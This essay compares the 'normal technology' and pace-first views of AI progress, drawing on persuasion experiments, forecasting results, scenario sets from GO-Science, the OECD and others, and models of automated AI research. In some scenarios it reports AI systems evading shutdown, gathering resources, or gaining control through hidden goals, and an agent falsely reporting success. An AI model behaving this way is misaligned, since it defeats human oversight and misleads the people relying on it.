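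The top left of the chart is *technological determinism*, the belief that superintelligence will transform society by removing those bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this belief to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing capabilities. People at the bottom right treat existing professions, organisations and rules as fixed and insist that technology fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues put STABL at the top right, where people take both AI and the bottlenecks seriously.

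The charge of determinism is fair against anyone who thinks institutions will stop mattering. It is less fair against *AI 2027*, because its ending depends on a small committee's decision. People can also campaign to slow capabilities because they think institutions matter and need more time. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree, writing that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

Kapoor and colleagues are just as critical of people who defend existing institutions. They object to bans on legal advice from AI and to resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. In medicine, a determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while a sceptic points out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but ask whether regulators could make them faster, perhaps by doing some of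 the testing in computer simulations.

In 2025 the bottlenecks were mainly reasons to expect gradual change, but STABL also aims to loosen some of them. If it succeeds, AI will affect medicine sooner, so the forecast of "decades" is partly a prediction that reform will be slow. Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their case depends more on the later stages than on the limits on methods.

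Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further and treat AI as a kind of institution. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), they define a social technology as a systematic means of reorganising relationships among people, with markets and bureaucracies as earlier examples. A language model connects its users with the many people who wrote its training text, though users seem to be dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi think it is a mistake to see such models as early forms of self-motivated agents.

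They reject the idea of a coming Singularity, a sudden break in history caused by superhuman AI. In their view, the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and AI is another stage of it. They don't claim that the next stage will be slow or mild. They think its consequences are impossible to predict, and that social scientists and computer scientists should study them as they happen.

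The view of AI as a social technology fits a chatbot that summarises other people's writing better than an agent that works alone for hours. But a bureaucracy also carries out long tasks without a mind of its own, and people can still lose control of it, so calling AI a social technology doesn't settle how dangerous it is.

### The prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also made predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They expected teams of people with simple automated tools to be especially hard to beat. They thought people were already close to the best possible performance at both tasks, and that the calculating speed that lets computers win at chess was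 irrelevant in most areas.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

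| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against AI at human speed and length | 0.0 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. The gap closed only when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about 51 words at a time and wait about 92 seconds before each reply, instead of producing nearly 300 words almost at once as it normally did. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

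These results refute the idea that trained people are about as persuasive as anyone can be in a text conversation. They also undermine the reasoning behind the prediction, because AI won through speed and volume, which were supposed to matter little outside games like chess.

The prediction was about getting people to act against their own interest, which the experiments didn't test. Changing a rating requires no sacrifice, and although a donation costs money, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to charity as a test because people often give voluntarily. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites suicides that people have linked to chatbots. Such deaths are a serious warning, but without a human comparison they can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a trained person.

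Even so, the results weaken the safety half of the view. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would be easier to control if worries about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. An engineer can approve an AI system's dangerous plan without knowingly acting against their own interest if a persuasive argument convinces them that the plan is safe. The economic half is largely unaffected, since an AI system that wins arguments doesn't make a hospital reorganise any sooner.

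### The prediction about forecasting

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what it would mean for people to be near the limit. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event, given the information available, is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

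(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can reduce only the first term. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and one who says 60% expects 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor believe trained forecasters are already close to the minimum, so even a far more capable AI system could do only slightly better. Better polls would lower the minimum, but human forecasters could use those polls too.

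Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to give people the best possible forecasting ability. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability includes the tools people use, including AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that if every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people, AI can never outperform people. The original prediction avoids this problem if taken literally, because its wording gives people only "simple automated tools".

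The prediction has held so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites results from the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people who consistently beat others in forecasting tournaments. The institute's straight-line projection shows the models matching superforecasters by mid-2027.

If the models only matched superforecasters, that wouldn't refute the prediction either. If superforecasters are already near the minimum possible error, the models' scores should level off near theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if the models clearly beat teams of trained forecasters on geopolitical questions when those teams had the same information and simple tools of their own.

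## Where the two views agree and where they part

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, lists 11 points on which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. It followed a workshop on AI that July, hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. The participants, including Sayash Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then wrote the first draft of what the two sides had in common.

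### Normal until strong AGI

The central agreement depends on what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means. People use the term in many senses, so the signatories defined *strong AGI* as AI systems that can learn, adapt to new situations, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply.

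Until strong AGI exists, both sides expect AI to be a normal technology. When it takes over one task, people move to another, and whatever still needs people limits the whole process. A simple formula shows the effect. If AI instantly does a share *f* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating half of the work at most doubles the speed. Strong AGI would bring *f* to 1, because it could learn each remaining task as well as the people who had moved on to it, so no human step would hold the process back. The formula also gives a tenfold speed-up when 90% of the work is automated, so AI could stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect this, especially if AI takes a long time to go from doing most jobs to doing nearly all of them.

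Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal and their view will have failed. This is a small concession, since they think that scenario is very unlikely. If strong AGI came more gradually, their framework might still be useful. The other side concedes that, for now, industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust AI and build the workflows it needs.

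### Shared precautions

The signatories also agree that nobody has solved alignment. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and to keep today's systems from controlling data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions on their own. They support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. But Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can prevent much of the harm that alignment is meant to prevent, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

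All five think that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, even though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would become an intelligence explosion. A recent investigation gives some idea of how much outsiders can see. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. The public therefore knows that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, but can't check most of the evidence.

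### The expectations one year later

Both sides thought that by 2027 or 2028, AI might match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Progress towards this looks on schedule or early. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., May 2026) reported that models had started to saturate most major benchmarks, meaning scores were approaching the top of the scale.

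The two sides had already disagreed about what such scores would mean. *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam tests knowledge of the law, which a language model can memorise, more than the skills a lawyer uses with clients. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They see some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

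The signatories also said they wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may pick an inconvenient departure but won't send the customer to London, whereas an AI agent might get lost on the website, book nothing and report success. Nothing in 2026 has proved the signatories wrong, and OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are becoming dependable only slowly. Still, the signatories said only that failure is possible, and there are three years left before their date.

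Their prediction that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 has held up less well. In mathematics, where others can check a proof, AI was already making new discoveries independently by late 2026. Open-ended research is harder. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues reported that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced from such research.

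The agreement about dates has broken down. All five had thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033, all later than their medians when they published *AI 2027*. About a year after the statement, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to the definition of strong AGI, would arrive before 2028.

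The change came largely from METR's findings at Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. The Asterisk statement had predicted that automating part of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". The signatories never said how much would count as dramatic, so we can't tell from a factor of 1.7 whether they were right.

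### Whether a laboratory can build strong AGI

The two views differ mainly on the process that could produce strong AGI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think a company can build it largely inside its own laboratory, by automating AI research. *Lab vs. Life* gives an example from *AI 2027* that requires no customers, in which a huge number of automated researchers watch every training experiment and stop the unpromising ones early, freeing computing power for better ones.

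Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI needs feedback from real-world use, and that this feedback limits the pace of development. Waymo's self-driving cars, for example, had a problem that would be hard to find in a laboratory. One night, a group of them crowded into a car park reserved for idle vehicles and honked at one another. Each car may have driven competently, but the fault appeared only when many of them shared a real car park with neighbours nearby.

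They therefore describe AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. Whether an AI system can do everything a lawyer does depends partly on the courts, the clients and the unwritten habits of the firm. They also argue that people may not know whether someone has built AGI, even after the fact. This makes the dispute hard to settle, because a laboratory result that convinced Kokotajlo might not convince them.

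In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) traces the disagreement to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. Lifland and colleagues treat this step as one more research milestone, while people who expect slower progress often think it needs data from fields outside AI research. An AI company can quickly learn whether a new training method raised a test score, but a hospital may need months to learn whether a treatment plan worked, and may not share the result. METR's report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but Tadepalli is right that even excellent evidence of this doesn't show that the next step will be fast. A superhuman researcher might invent methods that need far less data, but METR's report has no evidence on that either.

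### Whether there is a coherent middle position

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a middle position is "surprisingly hard" to construct. They think the two views rest on different accounts of cause and effect, so anyone who mixes them risks inconsistency. For example, someone might expect AI to surpass every human expert by 2030 but hospitals to need another 30 years to adopt it. Unless that person has another reason for the 30-year delay, they have to say that such capable AI couldn't do the planning, software work and staff training that slow adoption, and that means accepting the diffusion-first account.

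Some on the pace-first side share this idea. *the future will be weirder than that*, an essay for animal welfare campaigners, argues that the only two plausible futures are that AI progress slows down or that superintelligence makes the world radically strange. It rules out a future in which AI transforms society but factory farming continues.

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* looks like a counterexample. Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs, gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034, and estimates a median delay of 10 more years before AI actually does half of those jobs. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs after they became invaluable there, and AI has so far spread faster. But Alexander's median estimate is that only four years will pass between AGI and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields.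 So in most of the futures Alexander imagines, superhuman AI exists while offices are still adopting the earlier kind.

These dates fall between those of the two camps, but Alexander explains them in mostly pace-first terms. Alexander expects AI to help with its own adoption, and thinks this effect will dominate once AI becomes superintelligent. Almost all of the chance Alexander gives to a delay of more than 10 years comes from regulation. Someone can therefore consistently expect slow adoption for a while without accepting the diffusion-first view.

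Tadepalli's position is closer to a real mixture of causes. A company could automate its AI research quickly, as the pace-first view predicts, and then have to wait for data from the outside world before its systems could master other work. Williams (2026) divides the question differently in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observing that predictions of imminent self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation each combine a claim about direction with one about speed and scale. A person can accept the direction and doubt the speed. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position, since they think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks.

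They also explicitly allow one kind of mixed view. Their economic argument, about barriers to diffusion, overlaps very little with their safety argument, about control without alignment, so they consider it coherent to accept one and reject the other. Someone could expect offices to change slowly and still fear that an AI system will escape from a laboratory next year. The warning about inconsistency is therefore best read as a demand that people with mixed views explain the causal links they assume, which some of them can do.

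### The four cruxes

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's overall view. Four of them separate the two sides.

| Crux | What the pace-first side expects to see | What the diffusion-first side expects to see |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI research speed itself up? | Progress keeps accelerating until AI no longer needs human researchers | AI does most research tasks, but people remain the bottleneck |
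| Must AI spread widely to matter? | A few companies or governments gain great power from AI the public can't use | Large effects come only after many people and organisations use AI |
| Do better models remove barriers to adoption? | Each new generation takes less time to get from release to heavy use | Adoption stays gradual even after large jumps in capability |
| Is pace given or chosen? | Companies keep racing unless governments or a joint agreement stop them | Choices about how people use AI matter more than choices about its speed |

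Narayanan bases predictions about AI research on software development, where many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. Narayanan expects researchers to hand over any task they understand well enough to specify, and to do the essential work between tasks themselves. The pace-first forecast requires AI to take over that work too.

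Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that recursive self-improvement was not a crux for them, but Narayanan has since given it more weight. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he calls the normal technology framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. But he still does not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

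One test of the disagreement about adoption is how many engineers AI companies need per customer. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the machinery maker John Deere, where they also work with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. Alexander expects AI to do this kind of work itself, by connecting to a company's systems and planning how to train its staff. If so, the number of engineers per customer should fall as models improve. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, customers will still need this help, and often a change in rules or working practices as well.

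The two sides are closest on whether people can choose how fast AI advances. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause or slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor usually focus more on how people deploy AI, but Narayanan has also warned that people could lose control if AI improved itself in a fully closed loop. He considers that loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

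## Scenario sets that treat capability as one uncertainty among several

One can find out how much depends on capability by comparing scenarios in which AI is equally capable. If they still differ a great deal in jobs, safety or politics, something other than capability must account for the difference. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which GO-Science published in June 2026, allows this comparison because two of its five scenarios share the lowest capability score and another two share the middle one. *AI 2027* doesn't, because it follows a single path up to its branch point. Comparing the GO-Science scenarios shows what a large group of experts thinks could happen at a given level of capability, not what will happen.

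### How GO-Science arrived at five futures

The method dates from 2023. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the first edition, describes how the team began with 27 smaller uncertainties, such as whether AI can improve itself and how much computing power is available. With the help of more than 70 experts, the team grouped these into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. For each one it wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Five factors with two outcomes each give

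2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

possible scenarios.

To reduce the number, the team checked every pair of outcomes from different factors and discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Futures researchers call this *morphological analysis*. There are 40 such pairs, and ruling out one removes eight of the 32 scenarios, because the other three factors can still combine in eight ways. If the experts had decided that very capable AI and low use can't go together, for example, the team would have discarded every scenario with that pair, regardless of its outcomes on politics or safety.

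This step left 13 scenarios. Experts then voted, and the team kept five that it considered diverse and interesting enough.

The 2026 edition kept this framework but rewrote the evidence and the stories. GO-Science also separated labour displacement from adoption, which brought the number of factors to six. Each factor has a score from 1 to 5, where 1 is the lowest outcome GO-Science considers plausible for 2030 and 5 is the highest. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than in mid-2026, and an adoption score of 1 still means widespread use.

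Capability takes only three values, which GO-Science calls trajectories. If progress slows (1), AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If it continues (3), AI matches most people at most of these tasks. If it takes off (5), AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
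|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score isn't always good. A score of 5 on distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that access is cheap, while a 5 on displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers.

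### Slow Burn and Open Frontier

GO-Science describes AI's abilities in almost the same words in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. AI writes nearly all code and handles well-defined tasks as well as a competent assistant, but it struggles with open-ended work. It speeds up AI research without fully automating it. Progress slows after 2028 in both scenarios, in Slow Burn because developers run into the limits of their computing power, data and current designs, and in Open Frontier because international conflict disrupts the supply of chips.

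In Slow Burn, AI spreads through the economy at about the pace of electrification in the early 20th century, and few firms integrate it successfully. Firms limit what AI may do on their behalf because of unreliable systems, legal liability and public opposition. Most of the jobs lost are junior. Criminals use AI to attack computer networks, but defenders generally keep up.

In Open Frontier, *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, come close to the best private ones. Businesses can cheaply adapt these models to their own work, so AI spreads about as fast as the internet did, and a sizeable minority of firms build it into their work. Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. But attackers can also adapt the models and remove their safeguards. AI systems can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally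 lose control of AI systems, some of which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

GO-Science evidently thinks loss of control could happen even after progress has slowed, if powerful models are easy to get and hard to monitor. The pace-first view, by contrast, links loss of control to fast progress.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of openness, however, because several factors change at once. GO-Science expects people to use AI systems more if they consider them secure, yet Open Frontier has lower security and higher adoption than Slow Burn. GO-Science seems to have decided that low prices and flexibility would outweigh the fear of attack. Another team could reasonably have decided that a few serious incidents would scare most businesses away.

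### Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy

In these two scenarios, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month, and adoption is high. The scenarios differ most in what happens to workers and how countries treat one another.

In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mostly use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, so unemployment stays stable and wages rise. Several American companies lead the field, and the UK's allies agree on safety standards after some dangerous incidents.

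In Transformation Economy, firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new work. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market, so much of the profit from AI leaves the UK. People who lose their wages also spend less. These effects almost cancel out the growth that such capable AI would otherwise bring. GO-Science therefore expects less benefit to the British economy here than in Open Frontier, where AI is weaker and fewer firms use it.

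### What changes when capability changes

The first two columns of numbers show how far apart the scenarios are when capability is the same. The last column shows how much the average score changes when capability rises from 1 to 3.

| Outcome | Gap at capability 1 | Gap at capability 3 | Change in average from capability 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution and access | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Security | 2 | 1 | +1.5 |
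| Adoption | 2 | 1 | +2.5 |
| Labour displacement | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 4 | +0.5 |

Adoption is the only outcome that varies more with capability than within either pair. Labour displacement and cooperation depend more on the other factors. AI is much more capable in Augmented Growth than in Open Frontier, but it displaces fewer workers. If GO-Science is right about what is plausible, a minister who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still know little about unemployment or international politics.

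The result for adoption favours the pace-first view, but it largely follows from GO-Science's assumption that adoption generally rises with capability. In the scenarios with high adoption, GO-Science also assumed that AI becomes much cheaper than a human worker for the same job, so early adopters outcompete firms that wait. This is plausible for a competitive software market but less so for courts or public hospitals, which don't lose customers to faster rivals in the same way.

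Some outcomes change only with capability. At level 1, AI contributes to drug discovery and new materials. At level 3, it supplies important insights in several sciences and automates much of AI research, though with diminishing returns. At level 5, automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and decades of scientific progress take years. These differences are part of how GO-Science defines the three levels, so they aren't separate evidence that capability matters.

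Take-Off is also the only scenario in which an AI system with hidden goals gains control of critical systems. Transformation Economy has the same cooperation score of 1 but a security score of 4. Comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of Take-Off's greater capability, because their cooperation scores describe different situations. In Transformation Economy, countries such as the UK depend on foreign technology and have little bargaining power, while in Take-Off, an arms race as tense as the Cold War leads people to dismiss warnings about the system. With only one scenario at capability level 5, we can't tell how much of the danger comes from fast progress and how much from the race. A second level 5 scenario with a cooperation score of 4 would help to separate them.

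### How much weight the comparison can bear

The scores are judgements, and GO-Science has changed several to suit its stories. The 2023 version of Open Frontier, called "AI Wild West", had a capability score of 3. GO-Science lowered it to 1 so that the scenario would represent a slowdown. It also raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5, reasoning that mass job losses would require a great many firms to adopt AI. Both changes make sense, but they show that GO-Science sometimes started with an outcome and then worked out the score it needed. The table therefore summarises GO-Science's reasoning and can't be used to check it. The averages above also assume that every one-point step is equal, which nobody has established.

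GO-Science left out any response by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario. The omission removes one of the main ways institutions could change the result at a given level of capability. Retraining schemes, competition law or limits on automated decisions might make Transformation Economy look more like Augmented Growth. The comparison therefore probably understates the influence of British institutions. Foreign governments do act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, for example, the US government gets the best systems first, its closest intelligence allies get limited access months later, and the public waits several months more.

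### Scenarios defined by pace alone

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), defines its four classes of scenario by whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. For each class, Hobbs and colleagues estimate AI's level on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, and project the time horizons that METR measures.

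| Class | Assumption about time horizons | Software task AI completes half the time in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | They double once more and stop | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | They double at a constant rate | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month |

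Small changes in the assumption have very large effects. If the first doubling takes time *T*, and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

T × (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1)

Eight doublings of seven months each take a little under five years, roughly from late 2025 to mid-2030, and make the horizon 256 times as long. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, fewer than five fit into the same period, and the horizon grows only about 25-fold. If each takes 10% less time than the last, about 15 fit, and it grows roughly 40,000-fold. This range is good support for treating the pace of capability growth as uncertain.

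The nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed were just as uncertain. They mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the classes in which progress slows or continues, but all of them considered a wide range of results plausible. The lowest class is already out of date. It uses information up to October 2025 and puts the software horizon at four hours in 2030, but according to GO-Science the horizon had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the paper came out. Progress could still stop at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

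Because the four classes describe what AI can do, they can't show how much jobs, security or politics depend on those capabilities. Adoption appears mainly as a cause of the pace of progress. If firms see little gain in productivity, investors may put less money into AI and progress may slow, while quick gains could attract more investment and speed it up. Hobbs and colleagues also list regulation, public opinion and access to energy as influences on pace. Their scenarios therefore allow pace to depend on events within the scenario, although the four classes are organised by the capabilities AI reaches and not by the choices that led to them.

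### Scenarios that combine pace with concentrated power

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios in *The future of AI*. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) developed them for the think tank in *Advanced AI*, using expert consultation and morphological analysis. The two most important of the framework's many factors are whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings, so readers can compare futures with a shared history.

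In "Big AI", a few American companies sell AI agents that can carry out long tasks but still need human oversight. Both endings begin in early 2027 with the United States restricting large open-weight models. In one, Europe requires publicly funded models to be open, and a fictional European company trains a competitive model that customers can switch to if they dislike the American products. In the other, the American restrictions also apply to cloud providers abroad, Europe responds with heavier penalties, and American firms withdraw services for which Europe has no good substitute.

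AI is about equally capable in the two endings. Whether a few companies can put pressure on Europe depends on how far the restrictions reach and whether Europe has its own supplier. This fits the diffusion-first view better than the pace-first one, though Europe needs a fairly capable model of its own to have a choice.

The endings of "Plateau", by contrast, depend on capability. A leading company spends heavily on one last, enormous training run. If the run brings only modest gains, investors lose interest and people gradually learn to use the AI they already have. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases an open-weight model of similar quality, hackers remove its safeguards, and attacks overwhelm shops, delivery networks and local governments. This second ending also depends on the rival deciding to release its model and governments ignoring the warnings.

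### The combinations that are missing

None of GO-Science's scenarios combines fast capability with slow adoption. Adoption is never below 4 once capability reaches 3. GO-Science says the combination is possible and could mean less labour displacement. Hobbs and colleagues give it only a sentence in each of the two classes with the fastest progress, and don't describe what such a society would be like.

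The Centre for Future Generations doesn't use adoption as one of its two main variables, so its design doesn't ensure that any scenario combines high capability with slow adoption. "Plateau" assumes slow adoption but also limited capability. "Diplomacy" comes closer because companies keep their most capable models for their own research, but they sell weaker ones, which businesses adopt quickly and profitably.

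GO-Science's set also lacks the opposite case, in which capability slows but nearly everyone adopts AI. Its adoption score at the lowest capability level never exceeds 3. The first ending of "Plateau" partly fills this gap. By 2029, AI is cheap, widely available and a normal part of daily life, even though the best systems have hardly improved. GO-Science also has no Take-Off scenario in which AI is secure or many countries share the most advanced systems.

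Fast capability with slow adoption is the most serious omission, because the two views disagree sharply about whether AI has to spread widely to matter. The omission also affects planning. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted GO-Science's work, it assumed high capability and asked how the health system would use and govern AI. It started from Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which all have adoption scores of 4 or 5. A planner who wanted to study hospitals that could buy excellent AI but rarely used it would have to write a new scenario.

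## Whether automated AI research can speed up AI progress

Most fast scenarios depend on a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems do more of the next round of research. If the loop is strong, progress keeps getting faster even when a company hires nobody and buys no more computers. If it is weak, progress speeds up somewhat and then stays at that speed.

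*AI 2027* describes a strong feedback loop, in which OpenBrain's progress multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to about 50 in September 2027. Lifland told AXRP that this speedup takes the story from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. The multiplier covers only progress in algorithms (the methods companies use to train and run their models), not growth in computing power.

### When each improvement comes sooner than the last

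Whether progress accelerates depends on how much harder improvements become to find. Let *A* be the quality of a company's AI software and *K* all the research effort it has put in so far. A simple model is

A = K^r

where *r* is the return to research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, so that software twice as good adds research effort twice as fast. To double *A*, the company has to multiply *K* by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But its AI researchers are also twice as good when they start, which halves the time:

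length of a doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much work as the last but takes only 0.79 times as long. At r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much work and takes 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the fifth takes just over two months at r = 1.5 and about 20 months at r = 0.7.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time until software is 32 times as good |
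|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 59 months |

AI improves itself in every row, but progress speeds up only when *r* is above 1. At *r* = 1.5, the formula gives infinitely good software after about 29 months, which is impossible. Physical limits or a shortage of something the formula leaves out would have to stop the process first.

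Published values for the return to research are largely guesswork. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a METR research note from February 2026, Thomas Kwa assumes a range equivalent to an *r* between 1 and about 3.3, and calls such values educated guesses. Taken alone, this range suggests that the loop would accelerate. But it applies to research effort that combines labour and computing power, and AI researchers supply only the labour.

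### Research that waits for experiments

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on work that AI can't speed up. AI then makes the coding ten times faster. The coding takes two hours, the rest still takes 20, and the researcher finishes a 40-hour week's work in 22 hours, a gain of only 1.8 times. In general, if AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

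The most disputed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Researchers often can't tell whether a training method works until they train a model with it. A company that gained a million automated researchers but no additional chips could think of far more experiments than it could run.

Economists often describe this kind of production with a formula in which extra labour always helps, but by less and less:

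research output = labour^a × computing power^b

If *a* is 0.5, ten times as much labour multiplies output by 3.2. Kwa's ranges imply an *a* between about 0.1 and 0.35, so the same increase would multiply output by only 1.2 to 2.2. The model behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts is slightly stricter, because unlimited amounts of one input can't produce unlimited progress while the other stays fixed.

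This changes the condition for acceleration. METR's note uses β, with values from 0.3 to 1, to measure how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling would take 2^(β − *a*) times as long as the last, so progress would accelerate only if *a* were larger than β. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, each doubling takes about 1.36 times as long as the last, which is close to the result at r = 0.7. Progress accelerates only if *a* is near the top of its range and β is near the bottom of its range. Whether there is an intelligence explosion can therefore depend on which side is right about computing power.

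### Two models of the loop

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) suggests a way AI research could speed up despite the shortage of computing power. It separates coding from *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A researcher who can pick the one useful experiment out of ten can learn as much with a tenth of the computing power. The model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

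| Stage | Milestone at the end | What sets the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Automated Coder, which can replace all of a company's programmers | Growth in time horizons, computing power and research labour |
| Automating research taste | Superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human | How much faster coding helps, how good AI's taste already is, and how quickly it improves |
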